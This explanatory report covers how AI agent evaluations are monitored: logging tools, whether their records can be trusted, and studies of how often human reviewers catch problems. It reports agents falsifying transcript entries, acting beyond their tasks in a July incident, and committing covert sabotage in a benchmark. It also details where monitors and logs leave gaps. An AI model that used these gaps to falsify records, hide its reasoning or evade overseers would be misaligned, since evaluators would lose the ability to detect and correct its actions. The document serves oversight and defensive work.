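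Other causes are easier to control. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several related risks, including training a model under pressure from a monitor, and adds one of its own, a reward that does not match what the developer wanted. When Anthropic adapted its new live classifier for training, it modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

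Evaluators who did not train the model can measure these effects, but can't prevent them. They could repeat Anthropic's comparison on each new model by running the same monitor on the same kinds of bad runs, with and without access to the model's reasoning. If the reasoning improves detection less with each new model, they should rely more on actions, network records and system logs.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a more detailed version of this idea. It describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and suggests an indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem, monitoring first failed at the earliest broken condition. In the Mythos 5 case, the last condition clearly failed. An earlier one may have failed too, because Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested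 that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. A better monitor could fix the failure to catch the harm, but not a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state.

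## Which tools record a run, and can the record be trusted?

A monitor that reads transcripts is limited by how complete and accurate they are. Most evaluators record their runs with the same few tools, each of which leaves something out. An investigator usually has to combine several records and consider whether the agent could have falsified any of them.

### What Inspect records

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, writes a log for each task it evaluates, even if the evaluation fails or someone interrupts it. According to AISI's *Log Files*, the log holds the configuration, errors and token use, along with each run's input, output, score and sequence of events.

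By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for any call that fails, but an evaluator can choose to save them all. Either way, Inspect saves the identifiers that most large providers give to each request and response, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular call.

UK AISI's *Setting Limits* says that Inspect still scores a run that reaches a limit, nearly always as incorrect, so the score alone doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a run that ended early. Evaluators can also limit the number of turns (model responses). A token limit can use a formula, such as a tenth of the input tokens plus all of the output tokens, which suits long runs because most of their input is earlier text that the model rereads.

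Inspect checks the token limit only when the harness calls the model, so a command that hangs for hours will not trigger it. The working-time limit can also miss activity, because it doesn't count background processes in the sandbox while the run is waiting. AISI therefore recommends always setting a clock-time limit too.

UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes a live view of an evaluation that shows each active run's token use, time since last activity and current operation. The current operation helps to show whether a run that has been quiet for seven minutes is stuck or is waiting for a slow model or a person's approval. The live view leaves out the agent's text by default, because that text could contain instructions aimed at a person or AI monitor reading it. As a result, the monitor sees little more than counts and timings.

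UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists work during October on live monitors called sentinels. Inspect can now use an old log to rebuild the steps that a sentinel would have seen, using the same code as in a live run. This makes it easier to test a new monitor on past incidents.

### Searching finished transcripts

AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, which searches large collections of transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains that each search uses a scanner, which uses either a text pattern or a language model to look for a particular issue. Scout reads transcripts from Inspect, Claude Code and several other logging tools, and it can check a scanner's results against examples that people have labelled. A scanner can also run as a scorer, and AISI's software then stores its result in the evaluation log with the other scores.

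By default, Scout removes system messages before a model reads the transcript, according to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*. This could cause serious errors because evaluators often put an agent's standing instructions in a system message. If the scope is there too, the scanner can't distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones. The evaluator should either include system messages or repeat the scope in the scanner's instructions.

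Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, also analyses transcripts. Transluce's *Inspect* describes functions that import a whole directory of Inspect logs. Evaluators can therefore use Scout and Docent on the same runs, but neither can find an event missing from the logs.

### METR's Hawk

Hawk, METR's platform for running Inspect evaluations on Amazon's cloud, collects some records that Inspect does not. According to METR's *Architecture*, the program running the evaluation is separate from the agent's sandbox and reaches models through a proxy. The proxy logs the user, model, token count and estimated cost of each call, according to METR's *Security*. In stricter configurations, another proxy handles the sandbox's web traffic and labels each log entry with the run's identifier. METR calls this traffic log "best effort", meaning it can lose records. The proxy does count the entries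 it deliberately leaves out, so those gaps are visible.

METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* describes how a person can follow a run's conversation live and cancel a tool call or the whole run. After the run, Hawk can apply Scout's scanners to the transcripts. The example in METR's *Running Scout Scans* includes scanners for cheating, deliberate underperformance and broken environments.

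Hawk can also copy data from unfinished runs into a searchable database within about a minute. This feature is off by default, and if an evaluator turns it on without enabling a second setting, it copies nothing and gives no warning. The database's status column shows "success" for runs still in progress, although another field marks their data as provisional. An evaluator can catch both problems by starting a test run and checking how it appears in the database.

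For riskier evaluations, Hawk offers small virtual machines with much stricter recording. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that, on two of their three network settings, a program can't start until the system has recorded it. If that takes more than 10 seconds, the program doesn't run, and the machine halts if it loses such a record. Waiting for the record can make a run much slower. On half a processor, a loop that started one program after another made about 35 starts a second, compared with 410 without the wait. With 64 such loops at once, the wait made no difference.

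CNCF gives the opposite advice to companies that run agents in production, saying that sending telemetry should never hold up the agent. If logging fails, the company loses some telemetry but its service continues. This makes sense for an agent that answers customers' questions. METR's approach is better when an agent's task is to break into computers, because letting the agent run unrecorded for an hour is worse than losing an hour of work.

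### A common format for agent records

OpenTelemetry is an open telemetry standard that lets evaluators combine records from different tools. Its basic record is a span, which describes one operation and has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. Related spans share a trace identifier and form a tree. One span might cover a whole run, with spans below it for each model call, tool call and helper agent. CNCF organises its agents' records this way.

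OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI specify names for the fields that describe model and tool calls. For a model call, the fields include the provider, model, response identifier, and numbers of input and output tokens. For a tool call, they include the tool's name and a call identifier. Prompts, arguments and results are optional because they can be long or sensitive.

In its 2025 releases, OpenTelemetry marked these conventions as still in development, which means names could change. One release that year renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search under the old name would miss newer runs. An evaluator should save the version of the conventions with each run.

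Here is an invented record of one tool call, with shortened identifiers:

```
trace_id                4f1c09
span_id                 91b2
start                   2026-12-01T14:03:07.412Z
end                     2026-12-01T14:03:09.870Z
gen_ai.operation.name   execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name        bash
gen_ai.tool.call.id     call_27
eval.run.id             run_0418
eval.container.id       c7e9
eval.command.pid        5121
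```

The evaluator adds the last three fields. OpenTelemetry has a standard field for a process ID, but it normally identifies the program sending the telemetry, which here is the harness. The record that UK AISI's Inspect prints at launch has the same limitation, since it links the evaluation's ID to the evaluation's own process. To find the agent's command, the evaluator needs the ID of the process in the sandbox.

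| To find | Use these fields | To search |
|---|---|---|
| The process | container, process number and start time | the kernel sensor's process records |
| A network connection | container, process number and time | the kernel sensor's connection records |
| The proxy's entry for that connection | run identifier and time | the proxy's log |
| The cost | tool-call identifier | the model response that requested the call |

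The start time matters because operating systems reuse process numbers. If the command started other programs, the process tree links them to process 5121. The tool call itself uses no tokens, so its cost comes from the model call that requested it. That model call's record contains the token counts needed to calculate a price, and a response identifier that matches it to the provider's record.

### Why run identifiers and clocks matter

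If a service's log entries don't include a run identifier, an investigator has to match them to the harness's records by time. Suppose 1,200 agents each send a request to the same service every 30 seconds, or 40 requests a second in total. If the service's clock and the harness's clock may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, each log entry could match about 160 requests. If the clocks agree to within 10 milliseconds, each entry will usually match only one or two.

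OpenAI had recognised this problem before July. Its network controls were meant to address, among other risks, "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". But its workloads shared a credential for Artifactory, which made attribution difficult there.

The names that agents gave themselves were a poor substitute. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the July message board named itself after its task, and another agent with the same task later chose a name that began the same way. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, first to run more experiments and clarify how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and again when OpenAI offered a more complete set of transcripts.

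Even with perfect identifiers, an investigator needs accurate clocks to work out the order of events. If one machine's clock is three seconds slow, an agent may appear to have used a password before another agent posted it. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the timestamps in their data and warn of small errors. Such errors matter little in their hourly charts but could undermine a claim about which of two agents acted first. Evaluators should synchronise every machine to the same time source, write all times in UTC and number the events from each source so that they can detect missing records.

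However, CNCF warns against using run identifiers as labels in the systems that store totals for dashboards, because thousands of new labels a day can crash the server. A dashboard can therefore show that errors have risen, but not which run caused the rise. The evaluator has to search the traces for the run by the time and type of error.

### The tools compared

| Tool | What it covers | When | Main gaps |
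|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect logs | model calls, tool calls, tokens, scores | mainly afterwards | what programs do inside the sandbox |
| Inspect's control channel | activity, waiting time, tokens, errors | live | agent's text, by default |
| Inspect Scout | anything in a transcript | usually afterwards | events missing from the transcript, and system messages by default |
| Docent | imported transcripts | afterwards | events missing from the transcript |
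| Hawk | Inspect's data, model costs, some web traffic and program starts | both | depends on the sandbox and settings |
| OpenTelemetry | whatever the evaluator's software sends | either | collects nothing until someone adds it to the software |

A sensible minimum is Inspect or an equivalent harness, a kernel sensor to record activity in the sandbox, and a log at the network boundary, all using the same run identifiers. Scout and Docent help with reading the results, but they don't replace any of these.

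### What sampling and shortening lose

Companies with a lot of traffic often keep only a sample of their traces. If the software randomly selects 10% of traces to keep as they begin, it keeps no trace for 90% of runs. If the harness, the sandbox and the proxy each make that choice independently, an investigator would find all three records for only one run in 1,000.

Some systems wait until each trace is complete, then keep those that were slow or had errors. This works well for a web request that takes half a second. For a run that lasts two days, the system has to hold all the data until the end. It may also discard a harmful run that finished quickly and without errors.

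Removing text does less damage than removing whole records. By default, METR's model proxy logs the details of every call but not the text exchanged. An investigator can still count the calls, calculate their cost, and read the content in the transcript.

Shortening can also leave gaps in the record. Inspect cuts off tool results above a set length, so a log can lack the rest of a program's output. Context resets can remove even more. UK AISI reports that, until a fix in October, recovering from some overlong conversations dropped the run's original input from the recorded conversation, so scorers and reviewers no longer saw the task. The safest record keeps both the full history and the shortened version that the model received, because an agent may have broken a rule that was no longer in its context.

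### False entries in transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages, where the transcript did not match what the agent had run, in roughly 7% of transcripts. That would be about 90 runs if they checked all 1,300. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

Both statements can be true. A log can be wrong because someone changed it later or because an entry was false when the software saved it. The 7% figure is about entries that were false when saved. If OpenAI means that agents did not alter its stored logs, the statements don't conflict. If it means that its graders and monitors had only accurate information, the statements are hard to reconcile, unless those systems used a different record from the transcripts the investigators read.

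OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts it observed, and successful tampering is the hardest kind to observe. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publishing their own, and confirming OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of their work. Until someone checks the transcripts against a separate record, it is safest to rely on OpenAI's statement only in its narrower sense.

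False passages on this scale probably don't change the main account of the July incident, which rests on many transcripts and tens of thousands of messages. They matter more when a conclusion depends on one action in one run, because the transcript alone isn't enough evidence for it.

Software faults can also make a record wrong without any deception. In October, UK AISI fixed a fault in Inspect that could let an agent's commands bypass transcript recording. It also fixed one that changed saved model inputs and outputs when an agent later edited a message, and another that undercounted tokens when one call led to several billed requests. Evaluators should note which version of Inspect produced each log, because updating it may not repair older records.

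### Independent records

The general remedy is to collect a second record outside the sandbox, where the agent can't write to it. The two records have to come from different sources. A false entry in a transcript will also appear in a summary written from it, but a network proxy's log doesn't depend on the transcript.

Hawk's stricter virtual machines partly follow this principle. They record traffic at the machine's boundary, but they record program starts inside the machine, where the agent also works. The machine halts when a record goes missing, which helps to compensate because the agent can't carry on unrecorded after a sensor fails. METR says it has not seen this kind of halt in testing, so nobody yet knows what trace it would leave in the host machine's logs.

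The evaluator should then send each record to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. Inspect's logs are not append-only. When staff correct a score with Inspect's editing functions, the log keeps the old value, the author and the reason. But UK AISI's documentation shows how to change a log in code and write it back, so this history helps honest reviewers more than it prevents tampering. Hawk has stronger protection because only one authorised service can permanently delete stored versions of a run's files, and that service is off by default.

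A hash chain can reveal changes to the record even if the storage fails to prevent them. Each entry's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its data, also covers the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The evaluator has to keep a copy of the latest hash on another system for comparison.

Append-only storage can preserve false entries, so evaluators also need to cross-check their records. Every command in the transcript should have a matching process in the kernel sensor's record, and a command without one deserves attention. An alert for every process missing from the transcript would go off constantly, because one ordinary command can start many programs and connections that the transcript doesn't list.

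Even this check will produce some false alarms. If the sensor loses one event in 10,000, a harmless run with 5,000 commands has about a 39% chance of at least one mismatch. Evaluators should measure how often mismatches occur in harmless runs before they treat one as evidence of tampering. METR's rule that a program must wait for its record also helps here, because a mismatch is stronger evidence of tampering when fewer events are lost.

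### Storage and privacy costs

Logs of long runs can become huge if the software saves the whole conversation with every model call. Suppose a run has 5,000 calls and each adds 4 kilobytes of text. Saving only the new text from each call takes 20 megabytes in total, while saving the full conversation every time takes about 50 gigabytes. UK AISI reports that removing this repetition and improving compression made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, with much larger savings on longer tasks.

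Network recordings take up more space. Hawk's strict virtual machines record every byte that crosses their boundary, and the system shuts a machine down when its recording passes about 8 gigabytes. A thousand runs at that limit would produce 8 terabytes. At an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $160 a month, which is little compared with the cost of running the agents. The shutdown is a more serious problem, because a task that needs large downloads may fail unless the evaluator puts the files in the sandbox beforehand.

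Storage is fairly cheap, so short retention periods are hard to justify. Hawk keeps most of its own service logs for 14 days by default, while METR keeps network flow logs for 365 days in its own deployment. With a 14-day limit, OpenAI's records of the June 26 takeover would have expired before the July 19 alert.

Privacy is a better reason to delete data, or at least to restrict access to it. An agent that breaks into a real company may copy customers' details into its own transcript. Logs also contain information about staff. METR's log of model calls includes each user's email address and network address, and is kept indefinitely unless someone sets a time limit. METR's optional archive of full requests and responses removes known credentials from certain places but does not search the rest of the text for secrets.

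CNCF recommends removing sensitive data from tool outputs before logging them. This can destroy evidence that an evaluator may need, such as whether two agents used the same stolen password. The evaluator can instead replace each secret with a code calculated from it using a private key. The same password always produces the same code, so a reviewer can match the two runs without seeing the password. The evaluator can also keep the original text in a separate encrypted store that only a few people can open.

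Logging who reads the transcripts helps to protect them, but the log has to be selective. In a trial, METR found that about 99% of the entries in its database's audit log were routine reads through a shared software login, so they did not show who had requested the data. METR stopped recording those reads in the audit log and relies instead on its request log, which includes the user's name.

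## How often do attentive people catch anomalies?

Complete and accurate records help only if someone notices the problems in them. In recent experiments, people who supervised AI agents or checked their work caught between 9% and 76% of the problems presented to them. They generally did better when judging the agent was their main task than when they were busy with something else.

None of these experiments covers a run that lasts for days. Most sessions took about an hour or less, so the results are only indirect evidence about someone watching an agent 40 hours into a run.

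### Supervising an agent while doing something else

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company hired 1,053 testers to work on a coding project with Claude Code, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

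The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the result to support making its automatic classifier the default, and it doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Even so, the miss rate could be well below 86% without these effects and still be high.

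In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people everyday tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with help from an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. When the only protection was a static notice about risks, 8.6% of people noticed anything unusual. With a reminder that stayed on screen, 20% did. With an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, still only 25% did. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the overall finding that few people noticed.

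### Judging an agent's work directly

People did better when their only task was to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

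With a plain approval prompt, volunteers refused 45% of the forbidden requests and 8% of the harmless ones. With the most detailed interface, which showed the original instruction and linked the request to the earlier steps behind it, they refused 76% and 14%. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Volunteers who saw the same facts in an ordinary log, in time order, refused 68% of the forbidden requests, and the difference between 68% and 76% could be chance.

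Finished work can be harder to judge because a sensible-looking process makes a wrong answer more convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check answers that an agent had found on the web. Participants recognised 39% to 65% of the wrong answers as wrong, depending on how the researchers summarised the run. They did worst with the flowchart summary, which put the most emphasis on the agent's process. The study was small and tested the summary designs on different mixes of tasks, but participants often cited the "reasonable" process when they accepted a wrong answer.

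In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers checked code from an agent. Some of the code passed the basic tests but contained a hidden defect. Although the researchers had warned them that the tests didn't cover everything, the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

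Reading transcripts for sabotage is the task closest to an evaluator's work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports results on transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent tries to complete a harmful side task without anyone noticing. Online raters with experience of evaluating AI, but no specialist expertise, judged whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. They were right 43.8% of the time. About two-thirds of the transcripts in the collection contained successful sabotage, so a rater who called every transcript suspicious would probably have done better.

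OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also did worse than that, at 57.8%, but it is a small model from 2025, so its score is weak evidence about current monitors. The researchers had removed the agents' written reasoning because it would have made the sabotage too easy to spot, so an evaluator who can read the reasoning should do better, at least while agents still write down what they intend. The raters did much better on conversations in which an assistant tried to talk someone into doing something unsafe, where their majority vote was correct 83% of the time. Non-specialists probably find it easier to recognise manipulation of a person than an extra step in a technical task.

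| Experiment | What people did | Problems caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | approved commands during a coding job | 14% | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | did everyday jobs with a compromised agent | 9% to 25% | not measured |
| Hossain and colleagues | approved or refused an agent's requests | 45% to 76% | 8% to 14% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | checked answers from finished runs | 39% to 65% | 0% to 17% |
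| Dissanayake and colleagues | checked and corrected an agent's code | 39% | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | read transcripts for sabotage | 44% of all verdicts correct | not reported separately |

The last four rows probably overstate how well reviewers do in one respect, because at least half of the cases in each study contained a problem. By contrast, Anthropic's first review of its evaluations found six bad runs in 141,006.

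### What users do in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and users see plans less often.

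Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to step in when something looks wrong instead of checking every action.

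*SWE-chat* (2026), which collected real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted an agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of its turns but objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. Most correction therefore came after the agent had finished, which works for mistakes a user can see and undo but is too late if the agent has deleted something. These sessions also involved much shorter stretches of unsupervised work than a long evaluation does, with only one turn in a thousand lasting more than 55 minutes.

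*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions without individual approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. Some cases involved both. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often review prevented it.

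Approval also becomes more common with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, and the typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same. Some of the extra approvals may still be justified, since the agents' code may have improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found signs of habituation in code review, with approvals changing steadily rather than suddenly. A supervisor who watches only for a sudden drop in a reviewer's standards may therefore miss habituation.

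### Telling runs apart and being willing to flag them

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer misses a problem. It assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each run is and flags every run above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer's impressions separate bad runs from harmless ones. The response criterion, written c, measures where the reviewer sets the threshold. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

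d′ = z(share of bad runs flagged) − z(share of harmless runs flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of bad runs flagged) + z(share of harmless runs flagged)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The following figures are invented:

| Reviewer | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 89% | 11% | 2.5 | 0 |
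| After becoming reluctant to flag | 69% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| After becoming worse at telling runs apart | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

The second and third reviewers miss the same share of bad runs but need different help. The second can still tell bad runs from good ones and needs a reason to flag more runs. Asking the third to flag more would mostly produce false alarms.

Applying these formulas to the pooled results from Hossain and colleagues gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the plain prompt and 1.8 for the most detailed interface, while the criterion falls from about 0.75 to 0.2. The extra information seems to have made people both better at recognising forbidden requests and more willing to refuse. Nobody outside Anthropic can make this calculation for its testers without their refusal rate on harmless commands, so their decline from 17% to 5% could reflect a change in either recognition or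 willingness to refuse.

Reviewers can reasonably be reluctant to flag runs when bad runs are rare. The criterion that minimizes the total number of misses and false alarms is c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′, where p is the share of bad runs. If d′ is 2.5 and 1% of runs are bad, c is 1.84, and a reviewer would flag only 28% of the bad runs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 runs, that means 72 misses and about 10 false alarms, compared with about 11 misses and more than 1,000 false alarms at a neutral criterion.

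An evaluator who rewards reviewers for overall accuracy therefore encourages them to miss most of the serious problems. If the evaluator instead counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral criterion becomes the best one.

### Long watches, rare problems and reliable machines

Psychologists have studied these failures since the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch for faint and infrequent signals. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer that moved one small step round a blank dial each second. The pointer made a double step twelve times every half hour. Observers missed about 16% of these in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. Most of the decline over the two hours therefore came between the first and second half hours.

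Researchers still dispute why people miss more signals the longer they watch. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See et al., 1995) combined 42 studies and concluded that sensitivity does fall over time, by an amount that depends on the task. *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2016) objected that many of these tasks produce almost no false alarms, which makes sensitivity (d′) hard to measure. A stricter criterion for reporting a signal or occasional lapses of attention can then look like falling sensitivity. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found evidence for lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention.

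People miss rare targets more often, even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that this was mainly a change of criterion, meaning that people became readier to say that nothing was there. Their ability to tell images with a target from those without one changed much less.

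People stop watching automation when it is reliable. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence and concludes that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for someone coding alongside an agent. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did several tasks at once while an automated system monitored for engine faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied.

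Signal detection theory fits this last case less well. A person who never looks at the screen hasn't set a strict threshold for flagging a fault. In the totals, missed checks look like lower sensitivity, even though the person might recognise every fault if they looked.

### Do the results apply to trained staff?

Students watching a dial for course credit differ from professionals who understand why the signal matters. Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argued that performance declines largely because researchers impose tedious tasks, rather than because of an inevitable limit on human attention. The results on rare targets have drawn a similar objection. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a hasty answer, which suggested that many had pressed the wrong button out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied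 that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even with the chance to correct themselves.

The best evidence comes from professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but 12% when they read the same images in a test set where half showed cancer. Training therefore doesn't remove the effect of rarity, even when a miss could be fatal. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and reported that simple practice didn't overcome it.

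The new studies of agents differ on whether expertise helps people catch problems. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Li and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other users, 6.8% compared with 9.6% under the weakest warning. Expertise may help people judge code without making them more suspicious of the agent that wrote it. An evaluator's security staff need both technical skill and suspicion of the agent, so a hiring test that covers only technical skill would not be enough.

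### What security analysts report

Security analysts are probably the closest professional group to people who monitor evaluations. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The study collected analysts' views, so the 99% in the title isn't a measured rate. The analysts said that many of their false alarms were really "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched the activity but there was a legitimate explanation that the tool had no data on. One example is a permitted scan in a hacking exercise.

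*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang et al., 2024) covered 115 million alerts from one security team over four years. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, most of them from failed attack attempts or benign triggers. At ten seconds each, even 24,000 alerts would take one person about 67 hours to read, so the team had to leave most of the work to software.

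An alert queue like this has the same problem of rare targets. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's runs, only about one alert in 250 would be real, which is rarer than the 1% in Wolfe's experiment. Each false alarm also gives the reviewer more reason to expect the next alert to be false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

### Seeing, judging and acting

A person can miss a signal, misjudge it, or judge it correctly and do nothing useful about it. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded enough of each programmer's work to tell these failures apart.

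| What happened to the hidden defect | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The programmer never produced evidence that would reveal it | 34 |
| The programmer produced the evidence but misread it | 5 |
| The programmer recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The programmer fixed it | 28 |

Most of the misses happened at the first stage, even though people did at least one check beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases. Many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to expose the defect. For the same reason, counting the transcripts a reviewer has opened would measure activity rather than whether the reviewer made relevant checks.

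Time spent was a better sign of whether programmers resolved a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Fixing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't prove that slower work is better, but when a reviewer clears complicated runs unusually fast, their work is worth rechecking.

Misjudgment seems to be more common when software has already flagged an anomaly, because people no longer have to notice it themselves. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened. By spring 2026, it was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, so the reviewers' workload is one plausible cause. The rarity of real problems is a less convincing cause,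 because during a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems that needed fixing.

Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make flags more precise. Making both changes makes sense, because reviewers who must explain each dismissal will soon resent a monitor that is usually wrong. OpenAI's responders made a similar misjudgment on June 27, when they traced an alert to the right agents but let the run continue.

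The third failure is harder to study. The "awareness-action gap" that Li and colleagues describe is an example of the first failure, because their participants understood a general risk but didn't see particular attacks. They rated a medical task as the most dangerous but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. The OpenAI team that saw agents using the internet in May is better evidence, since OpenAI describes no response.

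Losses compound across stages. If a detector flags 95% of bad runs, reviewers confirm 70% of those flags, and someone acts on 90% of the confirmed cases, only about 60% of bad runs lead to action. Raising the detector's rate to 99% would add less than three percentage points, while raising the reviewers' rate to 90% would add about 17.

### Which remedies work?

**Shorter shifts** have some of the oldest evidence behind them. In Mackworth's experiments, observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided the decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends shifts, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks for people who oversee agents, but didn't test these measures. Breaks can't fix a low starting point, and Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Watching a 43-hour run in half-hour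 turns would also take 86 turns, and each new observer would need to learn what had happened so far.

The evidence for **better information** is stronger for short tasks, but the information takes time to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the plain prompt and 33 seconds with the most detailed interface. At 33 seconds per call, reviewing a run with 5,000 tool calls would take 46 hours. Evaluators have time for this level of review only for a small number of consequential actions, such as publishing a package or contacting a real person.

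Detail can also mislead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements, ticked the ones the agent had met, and linked each to the evidence. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident than before. The ticks came from the agent's own reasoning, so the interface also ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly judged to be met.

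**Planted test cases** make problems less rare for the reviewer. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people catch more of the rare ones afterwards. Adding 50 planted problems to a queue of 1,000 alerts that contains four real ones would raise the share of problems from 0.4% to about 5%.

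The effect may not last long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. The same programmers improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their results, although practice may explain part of that. Regular planted cases with quick feedback are therefore probably better than an annual exercise.

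Planted cases also give an evaluator a measured catch rate for its own staff, which almost no organisation in this field has published. If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted cases, their true rate on such cases is probably between 57% and 80%. The cases have to include new kinds of problems as well as ones that resemble old incidents, or reviewers will learn to recognise the plants. Anthropic's experiment is a useful model of a safe test, because it changed only the text that testers saw, and approving the command ran nothing dangerous.

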